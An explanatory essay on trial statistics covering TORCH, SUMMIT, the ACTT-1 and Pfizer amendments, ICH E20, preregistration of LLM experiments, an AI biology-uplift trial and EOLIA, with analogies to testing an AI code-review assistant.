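Bartolome Celli, a TORCH investigator, asked "Is it a positive trial or a negative trial?" when he presented the results in 2006 (Patient Care Online, *CHEST Flovent-Serevent Combo Lowers Mortality Landmark COPD Trial*, 2006).

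Calverley and colleagues think the combination probably saves lives and that TORCH was too small to show it. They had assumed that 17% of the placebo group would die and hoped to detect a drop of 4.3 percentage points, but fewer patients died than expected and the drop was only 2.6 points. Also, 44% of the placebo group stopped taking their inhalers, compared with 34% of the combination group. Patients who stopped could then switch to real treatment, which may well have hidden part of the benefit.

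A miss this narrow is also very little evidence that a drug does nothing. The adjusted interval runs from 32% fewer deaths to practically no difference, so the result is inconclusive. A p-value of 0.048 would have been almost the same evidence as 0.052, so it would be strange to believe in the drug at one value and dismiss it at the other.

Some other arguments for the drug are weaker. A second planned analysis, which adjusted for differences between patients, gave a p-value of 0.03. The review *Mortality in COPD* takes this as a sign that the effect is genuine, but the analysis used the same deaths, and Calverley and colleagues corrected only the main comparison for the interim looks, so 0.03 is not comparable with 0.052.

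*Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes an analysis of the same data that supports a different interpretation. It compares everyone who took salmeterol, with or without the steroid, with everyone who did not. Salmeterol was associated with 17% fewer deaths, and there was no sign that the two drugs worked better together than their separate effects would predict. In the original comparison, patients on the steroid alone had died slightly more often than those on placebo. So even if TORCH did detect a real benefit, it may have come from salmeterol alone.

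Holding to a threshold fixed in advance makes it possible to know the false-positive rate over many experiments. A team that accepts 0.052 might also have accepted 0.055, and without a fixed limit nobody can work out how often it would accept a false positive. People also tend to reopen an analysis only when it has failed. Nobody at GSK would have looked for a reason to discount a p-value of 0.048. In draft guidance on multiple outcomes, quoted in RAPS's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, the FDA wrote that analyses of this kind can suggest hypotheses to test later but "do not yield definitive results".

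In May 2007, the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 2 that TORCH lacked "substantial convincing evidence" of better survival, according to Pink Sheet's *Advair Survival Claim In Question; Data Not Robust, But Can't Confirm* (2007). In August the agency declined to approve the higher dose for wider use in COPD, but it objected in its letter to something else, the lack of a comparison with the lower dose already on sale. Pink Sheet also reports that the advisers predicted a second survival trial might be impossible. This is probably the best argument for leniency, because a strict threshold does the most harm when nobody can repeat the experiment.

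The FDA's advisers do not always insist on the significance threshold. Citeline's *Breo Ellipta Review Pits Clinical Benefits Against Statistical Shortcomings* reports that a majority favoured approving Breo, a later GSK inhaler for COPD, even though it had not reached significance on all its main outcomes under the planned analysis. But they were judging whether to approve a drug, and they could do that without pretending that the trials had met their plans.

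Both sides have a point, because whether a trial passes its gate is a separate question from how large the effect is. TORCH missed its gate, so GSK was not entitled to claim a survival benefit. The best estimate was still a reduction in deaths of about 17%, with a wide margin of error, and that justified another trial. Anyone who objects to treating 0.05 as a sharp cutoff should also be wary of a p-value of 0.048, because if the true effect is exactly the one observed, an identical trial has only about an even chance of reaching significance again.

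### The larger trial that followed

The second trial, SUMMIT, tested Breo's two ingredients, close relatives of the drugs in Advair, in 16,485 patients with milder COPD and a history or high risk of heart disease. *Cardiac impact of inhaled therapy in the largest randomised placebo-controlled trial*, by Andreas, Janson and colleagues, reports that 6.0% of patients died in the combination group, compared with 6.7% on placebo. This was a 12% reduction, with a p-value of 0.137 and a 95% confidence interval from 26% fewer deaths to 4% more.

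SUMMIT had the same problem with secondary outcomes as TORCH. Lung function declined 8 millilitres a year more slowly on the combination than on placebo (p = 0.019), but this test came after a main outcome that had failed. Andreas and colleagues advise caution for that reason and doubt whether such a small difference matters to patients.

SUMMIT is weaker evidence than its size suggests that the FDA's advisers were right and the TORCH benefit was luck. It had 2.7 times as many patients as TORCH, but they were less ill and the median time in the trial was only 1.8 years, so the two main groups had 521 deaths between them, compared with 424 in TORCH. The designers had hoped for a 30% reduction, which Andreas and colleagues think may have been too optimistic. If the true reduction was the 18% found in TORCH before adjustment, SUMMIT had only about a 60% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold.

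A simple weighted average of the two trials gives a reduction of 15%, with an interval from about 3% to 25%. This suggests a modest benefit, but the average mixes different drugs and patients, and it includes the promising TORCH result that helped prompt SUMMIT. Only SUMMIT is an independent test, and its result was also indeterminate. The advisers were right that TORCH had not proved a survival benefit, though nobody has ruled one out.

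### Choosing the order in an oversight experiment

For the software company, the natural order is to test serious misses first, then overall detection, then reviewer time. An assistant could raise the overall detection rate by catching many trivial flaws while engineers who trusted it missed more of the serious ones. If detection were tested first and passing that test were enough to advance, that assistant would move on to real code.

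The order makes sense only if the experiment can detect an improvement in serious misses. The planned 470 flaws per group give 90% power for overall detection. If only 94 of those flaws are serious, power to detect the same ten-point improvement in serious misses is about 30%. Because serious misses are tested first, the chance of confirming better overall detection also falls from 90% to 30% or less.

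Researchers can avoid this in a test environment because they choose which flaws to plant. If they make 350 of the 470 flaws serious, power for serious misses rises to about 80%. The table shows how often each outcome would then pass at the 5% level in a fixed sequence. It assumes that the assistant saves little time because engineers have to read its warnings, so power for reviewer time is 30%.

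| Order of testing | Serious misses | Detection | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misses, detection, time | 80% | 78% | 24% |
| Detection, serious misses, time | 78% | 90% | 24% |
| Time, detection, serious misses | 24% | 27% | 30% |

The company loses fairly little by testing serious misses before detection. Testing reviewer time first would be far worse, because a useful assistant would usually fail to save enough time, and the company could then claim nothing about safety. A manager who cares most about labour costs might choose that order without noticing the effect. Spiers and colleagues describe the opposite temptation in drug trials, where sponsors feel pressure to put the outcomes most likely to succeed first, regardless of their importance.

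Once the assistant is working on real code, the company can no longer choose the flaws, and serious ones may be too rare to test first. When an important outcome has too few events, the FDA generally places it after a more frequent one in the testing order. The company could likewise test all customer-reported flaws first, provided that a separate harm gate still covers the serious ones.

A narrow miss is possible even when the tests are in a good order. Suppose that engineers catch 234 of the 350 serious flaws with the assistant and 210 without it. The p-value is 0.059, and one more catch would have made it 0.049. The result still misses the gate, so stage two stays closed and the tests of detection and time do not count as passes, however small their p-values. The company should report the improvement of 6.9 percentage points with its interval, from about −0.3 to 14, and say that the result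 is indeterminate, not that the assistant made no difference.

Unlike GSK, the company can repeat the experiment within days or weeks, so it lacks the best excuse for accepting a near miss. But a repeat of the same size would have slightly less than a 50% chance of success, even if the true improvement is exactly 6.9 points. For 90% power, the company would need about 1,030 new serious flaws per group, nearly three times as many as before.

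## Two COVID-19 trials changed midway, and the rules for amendments

A protocol amendment is a documented change to the plan after a study has begun. Most of the rules for amendments depend on whether the people making the change have seen the results. In spring 2020, researchers replaced the main outcome of a large trial of remdesivir, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, after patients had started enrolling. The change was legitimate because the people who made it had not seen any results. GSK could not claim success for TORCH on a secondary outcome after the main one had missed, because it would have been choosing the outcome after seeing the results.

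### A new main outcome for remdesivir

The trial, ACTT-1, compared remdesivir with placebo in 1,062 adults in hospital. It enrolled its first patient on 21 February 2020, when doctors knew little about the course of the disease. The main outcome was the patient's condition on day 15, on a scale from living normally at home to death. Choosing a single day is risky when nobody knows how long an illness lasts. If most patients are still in hospital on day 15, a drug that gets them home on day 20 instead of day 25 may look ineffective.

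On 22 March, the trial's statisticians proposed measuring time to recovery instead. Patients would count as recovered on the first day, within 28 days, that they no longer needed hospital care. Reports from outside the trial had suggested that COVID-19 often lasted longer than doctors had assumed. By then 72 patients had enrolled, but the statisticians did not know who was receiving remdesivir and had no data on outcomes. The amendment became final on 2 April, before any interim data existed. It made condition on day 15 the most important secondary outcome.

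This was the second change in three days. *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19* reports that the scale in the trial's public registry entry had gone from seven points to eight on 20 March. A reader who saw only the registry might well be suspicious, so it matters that the investigators also published who had proposed the new outcome and what those people knew.

| Remdesivir compared with placebo | Preliminary results | Final results |
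|---|---|---|
| Median time to recovery | 11 days against 15 | 10 days against 15 |
| Ratio of recovery rates | 1.32 (1.12 to 1.55) | 1.29 (1.12 to 1.49) |
| Odds ratio for a better condition on day 15 | 1.50 (1.18 to 1.91) | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.9) |
| Hazard ratio for death | 0.70 (0.47 to 1.04) | 0.73 (0.52 to 1.03) |

*Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19*, by Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues, reports the final figures. Remdesivir did better than placebo on both the new outcome and the old one, so the change did not decide whether the trial succeeded. Nobody could have known in March that day 15 would have been a good choice. About half the placebo group had recovered by day 15, which left plenty of room for a difference to show.

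The result for deaths is inconclusive, since the interval runs from 48% fewer to 3% more. This is a drawback of choosing recovery as the main outcome. *The statistical design and analysis of pandemic platform trials* reports that in ACTIV-1, a later trial of other COVID-19 treatments, two drugs failed to show a benefit on time to recovery but did reduce deaths. A team can therefore follow every rule for amendments and still choose a main outcome that misses the most important effect.

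The data monitoring committee had planned an interim analysis, but patients enrolled so quickly that the committee did not meet until 27 April, eight days after enrolment closed, according to NIH's *Peer-reviewed data shows remdesivir for COVID-19 improves time to recovery*. By then, the database held 482 recoveries, more than the design required. The committee recommended giving the results to the trial's sponsor, which soon made them public, and patients on placebo could then receive remdesivir. The results were released early, but all the patients had already enrolled, so the trial was not stopped early, as some accounts say it was.

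### If the committee has already looked

ACTT-1 changed its primary outcome before anyone had tested the old one. The statistics are harder if a committee has already looked at the old outcome and could have stopped the trial because of it. Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues (2025) work out how to handle this case in *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint*. Lori Dodd was also an ACTT-1 investigator.

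Patients who are in good condition on day 15 (the old outcome, A) also tend to recover quickly (the new outcome, B), so when A looks good by chance, B usually does too. If a trial stops because A looks good, B will therefore tend to look good as well, even if the drug has no effect on it. Testing B as though no one had looked at A would produce too many false positives. But treating the earlier looks as tests of B would be too strict, because nobody could have declared success on B at those looks.

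Yarahmadi and colleagues calculate a threshold that allows for the correlation between the two test statistics. The drug's true effect on A is unknown, so they assume the value that would produce the most false positives on B. In their simulated example, a trial with five planned looks stops at the third because A has a z of 3.02, above its threshold of 2.41. The researchers then learn from outside the trial that B is the better outcome. With a correlation of 0.715, the threshold for B is 2.09, and B's z of 2.24 exceeds it. If the committee had monitored B from the start, the threshold at that look would have been about 2.4, and the same result would have fallen short.

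The method assumes that the reason for the change came from outside the trial. If the researchers had compared A with B and kept whichever looked better, the one-sided false-positive rate would have risen from 2.5% to roughly 4%, given a correlation of about 0.7 between the two. Researchers therefore need to be able to show where their reason came from.

### The vaccine trial's missing look

The other amendment changed the timing of the interim looks. Pfizer and BioNTech tested their COVID-19 vaccine in more than 40,000 people, half of whom received a placebo, and counted the people who developed symptoms and tested positive. The original plan had interim looks after 32, 62, 92 and 120 such cases and a final analysis after 164.

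The benefit gate was Bayesian. At each interim look, the trial would succeed if the probability that the vaccine's efficacy exceeded 30% was above 99.5%. At the final analysis, 98.6% was enough. Efficacy is the percentage by which the vaccine cuts the rate of cases. If it is $e$ and the two groups are the same size, the vaccine group should have a share of

$$\theta = \frac{1-e}{2-e}$$

of all cases. An efficacy of 30% corresponds to a share of 41%. The designers described their uncertainty about $\theta$ with a beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown proportion, whose parameters were about 0.7 and 1. After $n$ cases, $v$ of them in the vaccine group, the parameters become $0.7 + v$ and $1 + n - v$. At an interim look, the trial passes if more than 99.5% of that distribution lies below 41%. This gives a simple limit on the number of cases in the vaccine group:

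| Total cases | Original plan | Revised plan | Most vaccine cases allowed | Observed efficacy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | First look | Dropped | 6 | 77% |
| 62 | Second look | First look | 15 | 68% |
| 92 | Third look | Second look | 25 | 63% |
| 120 | Fourth look | Third look | 35 | 59% |
| 164 | Final analysis | Final analysis | 53 | 52% |

On 9 November 2020, the companies announced that they had dropped the look at 32 cases after discussions with the FDA. William Gruber, who led Pfizer's vaccine research, told the news site STAT that they had stored participants' swabs instead of testing them during the talks. When testing resumed, the count was already 94, above the 62 needed for the revised first look. The committee analysed all 94 cases and found an efficacy above 90%. The final analysis had 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95%.

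Dropping a look for benefit is much easier to defend than changing an outcome. If the other looks and thresholds stay the same, a useless vaccine has one fewer chance to pass, so the false-positive rate cannot rise, no matter who made the decision or what they knew. A vaccine with an efficacy of exactly 30% would have had about a 0.6% chance of passing at 32 cases.

A vaccine that cuts cases by 95% would almost certainly have passed at 32 cases, so the change probably delayed the companies' announcement in the middle of a pandemic. But waiting gave them a more precise estimate of efficacy. Two vaccine cases out of 32 would have given an interval from about 74% to 99%, compared with 90% to 98% in the final analysis. The extra weeks also provided more data on side effects, which mattered because healthy people would take the vaccine.

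The move from 62 cases to 94 needs more care, because someone who knew the results could have resumed testing at a favourable moment. The companies knew roughly how many cases there were, but not how many were in each group. They gave little detail about why they made the change, and the announcement came a few days after the US presidential election. President Trump accused them and the FDA of holding back good news. The companies could have answered him well with a dated note, written before the election, giving the reason for the change and what each person knew.

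### How to judge an amendment

Both trials suggest asking who decided on a change, when they decided, what they knew about the results, and whether their reason came from the trial's data or from outside it.

| | Remdesivir trial | Vaccine trial |
|---|---|---|
| Change | New main outcome | Earliest look dropped |
| Who proposed it | The trial's statisticians | The companies, after talks with the FDA |
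| What they had seen | No outcomes and no group assignments | At most the total number of cases |
| When | After 72 patients, before any interim data | Before the first interim analysis |
| Source of the reason | Outside reports on the course of the disease | Discussions with the regulator |

An amendment should be judged mainly by what the people who made it knew about the results. Outside reasons for a change are easy to find. A manager who has heard that the main outcome is doing badly can always search for a recent paper that favours a different outcome. The paper may be sound, but the manager would not have looked for it if the results had been good.

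Data collected during an experiment can be an acceptable reason to amend the plan if nobody knows which group the data came from. The software company's plan for 470 changes per group assumes catch rates of 60% and 70%, or 65% overall. If the overall rate partway through is 50%, the company needs about 520 changes per group to keep 90% power for the same ten-point improvement, because results vary more when the rate is close to 50%. It can increase the sample size without comparing the groups.

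But people can sometimes guess the difference between the groups from the overall figures. If the company knows from years of records that its engineers catch 60% of such flaws unaided, an overall rate of 65% in two equal groups implies a rate of 70% with the assistant. This is likely to happen more often in oversight experiments than in trials of a new disease, since many companies already measure how their reviewers perform.

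It also helps to ask whether the amendment makes the gate easier to pass, as the late cut to the sabizabulin trial's sample size did. Even if that trial's organisers had seen no results, they would have needed a much better explanation for their change than Pfizer and BioNTech needed for theirs, which gave up a chance to succeed.

### What the draft E20 guideline covers

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and industry agree on common standards, endorsed its draft E20 guideline for consultation on 25 June 2025. The FDA issued the draft for comment that September. The guideline covers adaptive designs, which allow changes to a trial based on its interim results, as long as the protocol described the possible changes before the trial began.

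Neither COVID-19 amendment meets that definition. The draft excludes changes based entirely on outside information, such as ACTT-1's new outcome. It also excludes unplanned changes, even when a data monitoring committee proposes them after surprising interim results. E20 is therefore more useful for building flexibility into a plan than for changing a plan the team thought was finished.

The FDA's text of the draft sets out five principles. A trial should fit into a sensible programme of research and have few, simple adaptations. Before the trial starts, the team should specify the possible changes and the rule for making them. The design should limit wrong conclusions, give reliable estimates and keep knowledge of the interim results from affecting how the trial is run.

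On the first principle, the drafters warn companies not to substitute a complicated final trial for earlier, exploratory ones. A drug company should normally test a range of doses before starting a trial to choose between two. The software company should likewise test different prompts in a pilot, and bring at most two versions of the assistant into the experiment used to decide whether to open the next stage.

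Choosing between versions also exaggerates the winner's effect. If two versions each catch 70% of flaws and the company keeps whichever did better on its first 100 changes, the winner's catch rate on those changes will average about 72.6%. The draft asks for adjusted estimates where methods exist, for the same reason as after an early stop.

Changing the sample size after comparing the groups can more than double the false-positive rate if the analyst then uses an ordinary test. One solution is to fix the weight of each stage in advance:

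$$Z = \sqrt{w}\,Z_1 + \sqrt{1-w}\,Z_2$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the z statistics from each stage's data alone, and $w$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the assistant has no effect, $Z_2$ has the same normal distribution however many changes the second stage contains, so the team can choose the second stage's size after seeing $Z_1$ without affecting the false-positive rate.

Suppose the company planned two stages of 235 changes per group, with $w = 0.5$. After a first stage with a z of 0.95, it decides to double the second stage to 470. It then needs a $Z_2$ of at least 1.82 to pass. The second stage has twice as much data as the first but gets the same weight, so each of its changes counts for less than in an ordinary analysis. The company accepts this so that it can change the size of the second stage after seeing the first result.

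The draft expresses more doubt about sending more participants to whichever treatment is doing better. If conditions change during a trial, this method can create a difference where none exists. Suppose the assistant is useless and the company assigns 100 code changes to each group in the first month, when engineers catch 60% of flaws. In the second month, the code is easier and everyone catches 70%, but the group with the assistant gets 160 changes and the other group gets 40. Overall, engineers catch 66% of flaws with the assistant and 63% without it. Comparing the groups month by month would remove the false difference, and an equal split throughout would have prevented it. AI tools and the code they work on change quickly, so equal assignment is usually the safer choice for an oversight experiment.

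### Who may see interim results

ACTT-1's amendment was credible because the statisticians had no results that could influence them. To preserve that protection even when someone has to act on interim data, E20 recommends dividing the work among three groups. A separate statistical team, preferably from outside the company, prepares the interim analyses. The data monitoring committee reviews them and makes a recommendation. Designated people at the company then carry it out, usually without seeing the results. If the committee recommends stopping early, it may share enough of the data for the company to decide.

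The committee should include at least one statistician who knows how to monitor a trial of this kind, and its members should agree to the rule for changes before the trial starts. The draft generally favours statistical methods that let the committee depart from that rule. For example, two doses might work equally well while the higher one has an unexpected side effect, in which case a rule that considered only benefit would lead to a poor decision.

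Labelling the groups A and B is not enough to satisfy the draft, because people would still learn that one group is far ahead. The same restriction applies in trials where everyone knows who is getting which treatment, as is usual in an oversight experiment. An engineer knows whether the assistant is switched on, but doesn't need to know how the other engineers are doing with it.

Even the new sample size can reveal the results if it depends on the observed effect, because anyone who knows the formula can work backwards from the size to the effect. The drafters suggest allowing only a few possible sizes, or keeping the formula in a confidential document. The software company could choose between 470 and 700 changes per group and tell its engineers only that the experiment is still running.

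A small AI team may not have the money for a committee and a separate statistical group. It can still give the group labels to one person who doesn't work on the project and have a script report only "continue", "pause" or "stop". This works for gates that the team has fully specified. When something unexpected happens, such as an assistant leaking passwords into its comments, someone with access to the data has to decide what to do, so the team should name that person at the start.

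### The status of E20 and the objections to it

E20 was still a draft in mid-2026. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) lists only one newly final guideline after the ICH's June assembly, an annex to the ICH's rules on good clinical practice. At the next assembly, in November, the council adopted a revised guideline on drug stability testing, according to RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*. Anyone citing E20 as a final rule should first check its status with the ICH.

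Until the E20 draft is final, existing national and regional guidance remains valid. In the United States, that includes the FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive designs, which follows much the same principles and also concentrates on planned changes. But the FDA guidance is more useful for cases like ACTT-1 because it has short sections on unplanned changes and on changes prompted by outside information. It also discusses planned changes to the main outcome, which are not among the E20 draft's main types of adaptation.

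Drug companies and European industry groups generally praised the draft, but they complained that an adaptive design would take more effort to justify than a conventional one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). The draft does call for a "clear and compelling justification", including a comparison with simpler designs.

The critics have a point about simple designs. A fixed sample size is also risky, because it may rest on a poor guess about how often an outcome occurs, yet a company that chooses one has less to explain. The drafters accept that one well-planned look for benefit or futility may add very little uncertainty. But a full justification seems reasonable when a design changes the sample size, the participants and the treatment all at once, because it may be impossible to tell afterwards which change produced the result.

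### When an AI team can see the results in minutes

ACTT-1's statisticians could not have known how most of the trial's patients would fare, because those patients had not enrolled yet. An AI team lacks this safeguard because it can run a model on a few hundred tasks in about an hour, see which prompt gives the best result, and then write a plan for an experiment whose outcome it already knows.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much freedom this leaves researchers. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment testing whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number that someone has just mentioned. The versions differed in the model, the system prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none and others showed the reverse, so a researcher who reported only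 one version could have reached almost any conclusion.

Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect the data. Under the proposed template, they record the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, and the rules for handling refusals and unreadable answers. If an AI model grades the results, they also record its version and instructions. Researchers should also report what they tried beforehand. Testing fifteen prompts before choosing one is often just good preparation, but the chosen prompt may have done best partly by luck.

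This still relies on the researchers' honesty about their pilot runs. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to reduce that reliance. Researchers develop their method on current models and register it along with a list of eligible model families. They run the real test on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they cannot tune the registered prompts to that model.

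They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the true share was assumed to be zero. In the second, models judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, and the later day should have had fewer half the time. The tests covered 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second.

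Luck could explain much of the second figure. The researchers counted a false effect whenever a model chose the later day in at least 53% of about 100 pairs. A model that guessed at random would reach 53% about three times in ten, and would then fall short on a repeat about 69% of the time. The first task is more convincing, because a model that recognises human writing should label fewer than 3% of the reviews as AI-written. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering their plan in March 2026 and running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model no longer did so on the new one.

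Even so, roughly a quarter of the false effects carried over, so retesting on a new model does not replace a proper significance test. A company that tests its assistant this way also has to wait for a release and pay its engineers to review more code. This may be worthwhile if the company expects to switch models anyway, since it will want to know whether the benefit remains afterward.

### Planning for a model that disappears

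The template from Thomas and colleagues includes rules for when a model fails basic checks or its developer withdraws it. An oversight experiment needs similar rules, because the company usually doesn't control the supplier's schedule. If the team writes down the replacement rule at the start, it can handle a withdrawal as a planned change instead of an emergency amendment.

The rule could name the supplier's next model of the same type as the replacement, require it to pass a short set of technical checks, and state how the results will count. A gate that decides whether to ship code with the new model should depend on the new model's results, with the combined figure for both models reported alongside. Combining the results with the fixed weights from the formula above controls the false-positive rate only for the hypothesis that neither model helps. If the old model has a z of 2.6 and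 the new one 0.5, equal weights give a combined z of 2.2, which passes, although nearly all the evidence concerns a model the company can no longer use.

Some changes will still be unexpected. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends recording departures from the plan as they happen. If a team has to change its main outcome or how it measures performance, it should report both the original and the revised analysis, as ACTT-1's investigators did. It should also check whether its conclusions depend on changes to the AI system during the study.

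Reporting both analyses prevents a team from hiding the old outcome, but it doesn't settle which outcome controls the gate. ACTT-1's amendment settled this by naming the new main outcome before anyone had seen results. If the software company has already compared its groups, the original outcome should normally still control the gate. The company can use a better outcome in its next experiment.

The hardest case is a supplier that updates a model without telling anyone. The team may notice only because the assistant's warnings suddenly get worse, and then the reason for the amendment comes from the same results that the gate depends on. The company can avoid this by giving the assistant the same 50 test files every morning, separately from the experiment, and comparing its answers with the previous day's. If the answers change sharply, the team can pause the experiment and ask the supplier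 what happened, without looking at the results from either group of engineers.

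## Two inconclusive trials: AI help for biology novices, and EOLIA

A team can plan an experiment carefully, amend it only while blind to the results, and still get an inconclusive result. In summer 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory biology. The question matters because the same skills could help someone make a dangerous virus. So few people in either group succeeded that the result is consistent with a large benefit, a large drawback or no effect at all. EOLIA, a trial of artificial lung support in intensive care, also missed statistical significance, but its data point much more clearly in one direction.

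### Nine successes among 153 people

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, though nobody handled a dangerous virus. The staff who scored their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

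The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI access did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI access divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access might therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by as much as 2.6.

The interval is this wide because its width depends on the number of successes far more than on the number of participants. Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the risk ratio, whose standard error is approximately

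$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} - \frac{1}{77} + \frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{76}} \approx 0.65$$

The two group sizes hardly affect the result. With a standard error of 0.65, the interval runs from the estimate divided by about 3.6 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.6. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts, which gives a slightly narrower interval.

If AI access had doubled the success rate, each of the nine successes would have had about a two-in-three chance of being in the AI group, and that group would still have had four or fewer 14% of the time. If AI access had halved the rate, the group would have had four or more 36% of the time. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

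The planners had expected many more successes. Their pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect that difference with a one-sided alpha of 5%. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% without AI and 27% with it. At those rates, the trial would have had about 77% power.

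Most of the error came from two of the three core tasks. In the internet group, 55% finished the first task, close to the 53% the planners had assumed. But only 18% finished the second, compared with an assumed 58.5%, and 12% finished the third, compared with an assumed 42%. An outcome that requires success on every task is very sensitive to such errors, because a shortfall on any task lowers the combined rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate seen without AI, the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

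The trial looks more informative when the groups are compared by absolute difference rather than by ratio. The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, so the data rule out the 21.6-point improvement that the planners had hoped to detect, but not the planned ratio of 2.15. For misuse, the ratio is probably the better guide. If many people attempt something dangerous and few succeed, doubling the success rate doubles the number who succeed, even though the rate rises by only a few points.

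### Signs of a benefit in the other analyses

Hong and colleagues also report results that favour AI access. They planned some of these analyses and added others later.

| Analysis | With AI compared with internet only | Planned? |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the cell culture task, all participants | 68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059 | Yes, secondary |
| The same, people who met the attendance rule | 79.7% against 62.5%, p = 0.025 | Yes, supporting |
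| Time to finish cell culture | About six days sooner, p = 0.02 | Yes, exploratory |
| Reaching a halfway milestone | Higher in three of four tasks, none significant | Yes |
| Progress through the steps of each task | 81% to 96% probability of a benefit, depending on the task | Not listed among the planned outcomes |
| Pooled estimate for a typical task | Ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | No |

The cell culture result is the most promising, but it came from one of four secondary tests, each run at a one-sided 5% level with no correction for multiple testing. Hong and colleagues argue that a correction would be too strict because each task is a separate skill. This is reasonable for a reader who was already interested in cell culture, but not for one who picks it because its p-value was lowest. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would lower the threshold to 1.25%, and neither of the cell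 culture p-values, 0.059 and 0.025, would meet it. The analysis that gave 0.025 also excluded 25 people who missed too many sessions, and access to AI may have influenced who kept coming.

People with AI access did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results are weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so the comparisons largely repeat one another.

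The pooled estimate comes from a Bayesian model that combines all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between people. For the core sequence, it gives a ratio of 1.32 and a 78% probability that AI access helps. With the main outcome alone and no prior opinion, that probability would be about 36%. The higher figure comes from the other results and the model's assumption that AI has related effects on different tasks. That assumption may be roughly true, but the AI models often gave wrong answers in the second core task, where slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it.

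Pooling raises the lower limit from 0.24 to 0.74, which makes a large reduction in success unlikely. The upper limit happens to be 2.62 in both analyses. A rough calculation from the pooled interval gives about a 13% chance that mid-2025 models at least double a beginner's success on a typical task.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer effect with models from the same period. Its 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and those with AI access were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (2.63 to 6.87). Ten of them did many tasks each, alternating between working with and without AI, which provides far more information per person than a single success or failure after eight weeks. But someone who answers correctly on a computer may still be unable to make an experiment work. People in both of Active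 Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do things by hand.

### EOLIA's eleven-point difference

EOLIA tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in patients with very severe acute respiratory distress syndrome, a sudden failure of the lungs. An ECMO machine takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen, removes carbon dioxide and pumps the blood back. Doctors gave 124 patients ECMO early and kept 125 on a ventilator, with ECMO available as a last resort. Within 60 days, 44 patients in the ECMO group (35%) and 57 in the ventilator group (46%) had died. The risk ratio was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.04 and a p-value of 0.09.

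EOLIA's designers hoped to cut mortality from 60% to 40%. According to *Extracorporeal Gas Exchange for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, the trial stopped at 75% of its planned recruitment under a preset futility rule. As with conditional power in the aducanumab trials, a futility decision depends heavily on the effect the planners assume. A trial that is unlikely to confirm a 20-point drop in mortality may still find a smaller one that would save many lives.

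*Extracorporeal Life Support*, a review of the evidence, argues that the hoped-for 20-point drop in mortality was unrealistic and that EOLIA was too small to detect a 10-point drop. A simple calculation shows that even with all its planned patients, the trial would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a fall from 46% to 36%.

Doctors also switched 28% of the ventilator group to ECMO as a rescue, which would hide part of any benefit. The Hospitalist (2018) reports a later analysis that tried to correct for the switching and found a hazard ratio of 0.51, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.02. The correction makes the effect look larger but less certain, and it relies on assumptions about how the switched patients would otherwise have fared. The risk ratio for treatment failure, a secondary outcome, was 0.62. But a switch to ECMO counted as a failure in the ventilator group, so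 doctors who believed in ECMO could influence this outcome.

One editorial concluded that routine ECMO was no better than keeping it for rescue, but another concluded that "ECMO probably has some benefit in this context".

### How much depends on prior belief

Goligher, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018) tried to make the disagreement explicit in *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation for Severe Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome and Posterior Probability*. They reanalysed EOLIA with several priors, ranging from sceptical to enthusiastic about ECMO, and expressed each as an imaginary earlier study. A strong sceptic, for example, reasons as though a trial of 264 patients had found no difference in deaths.

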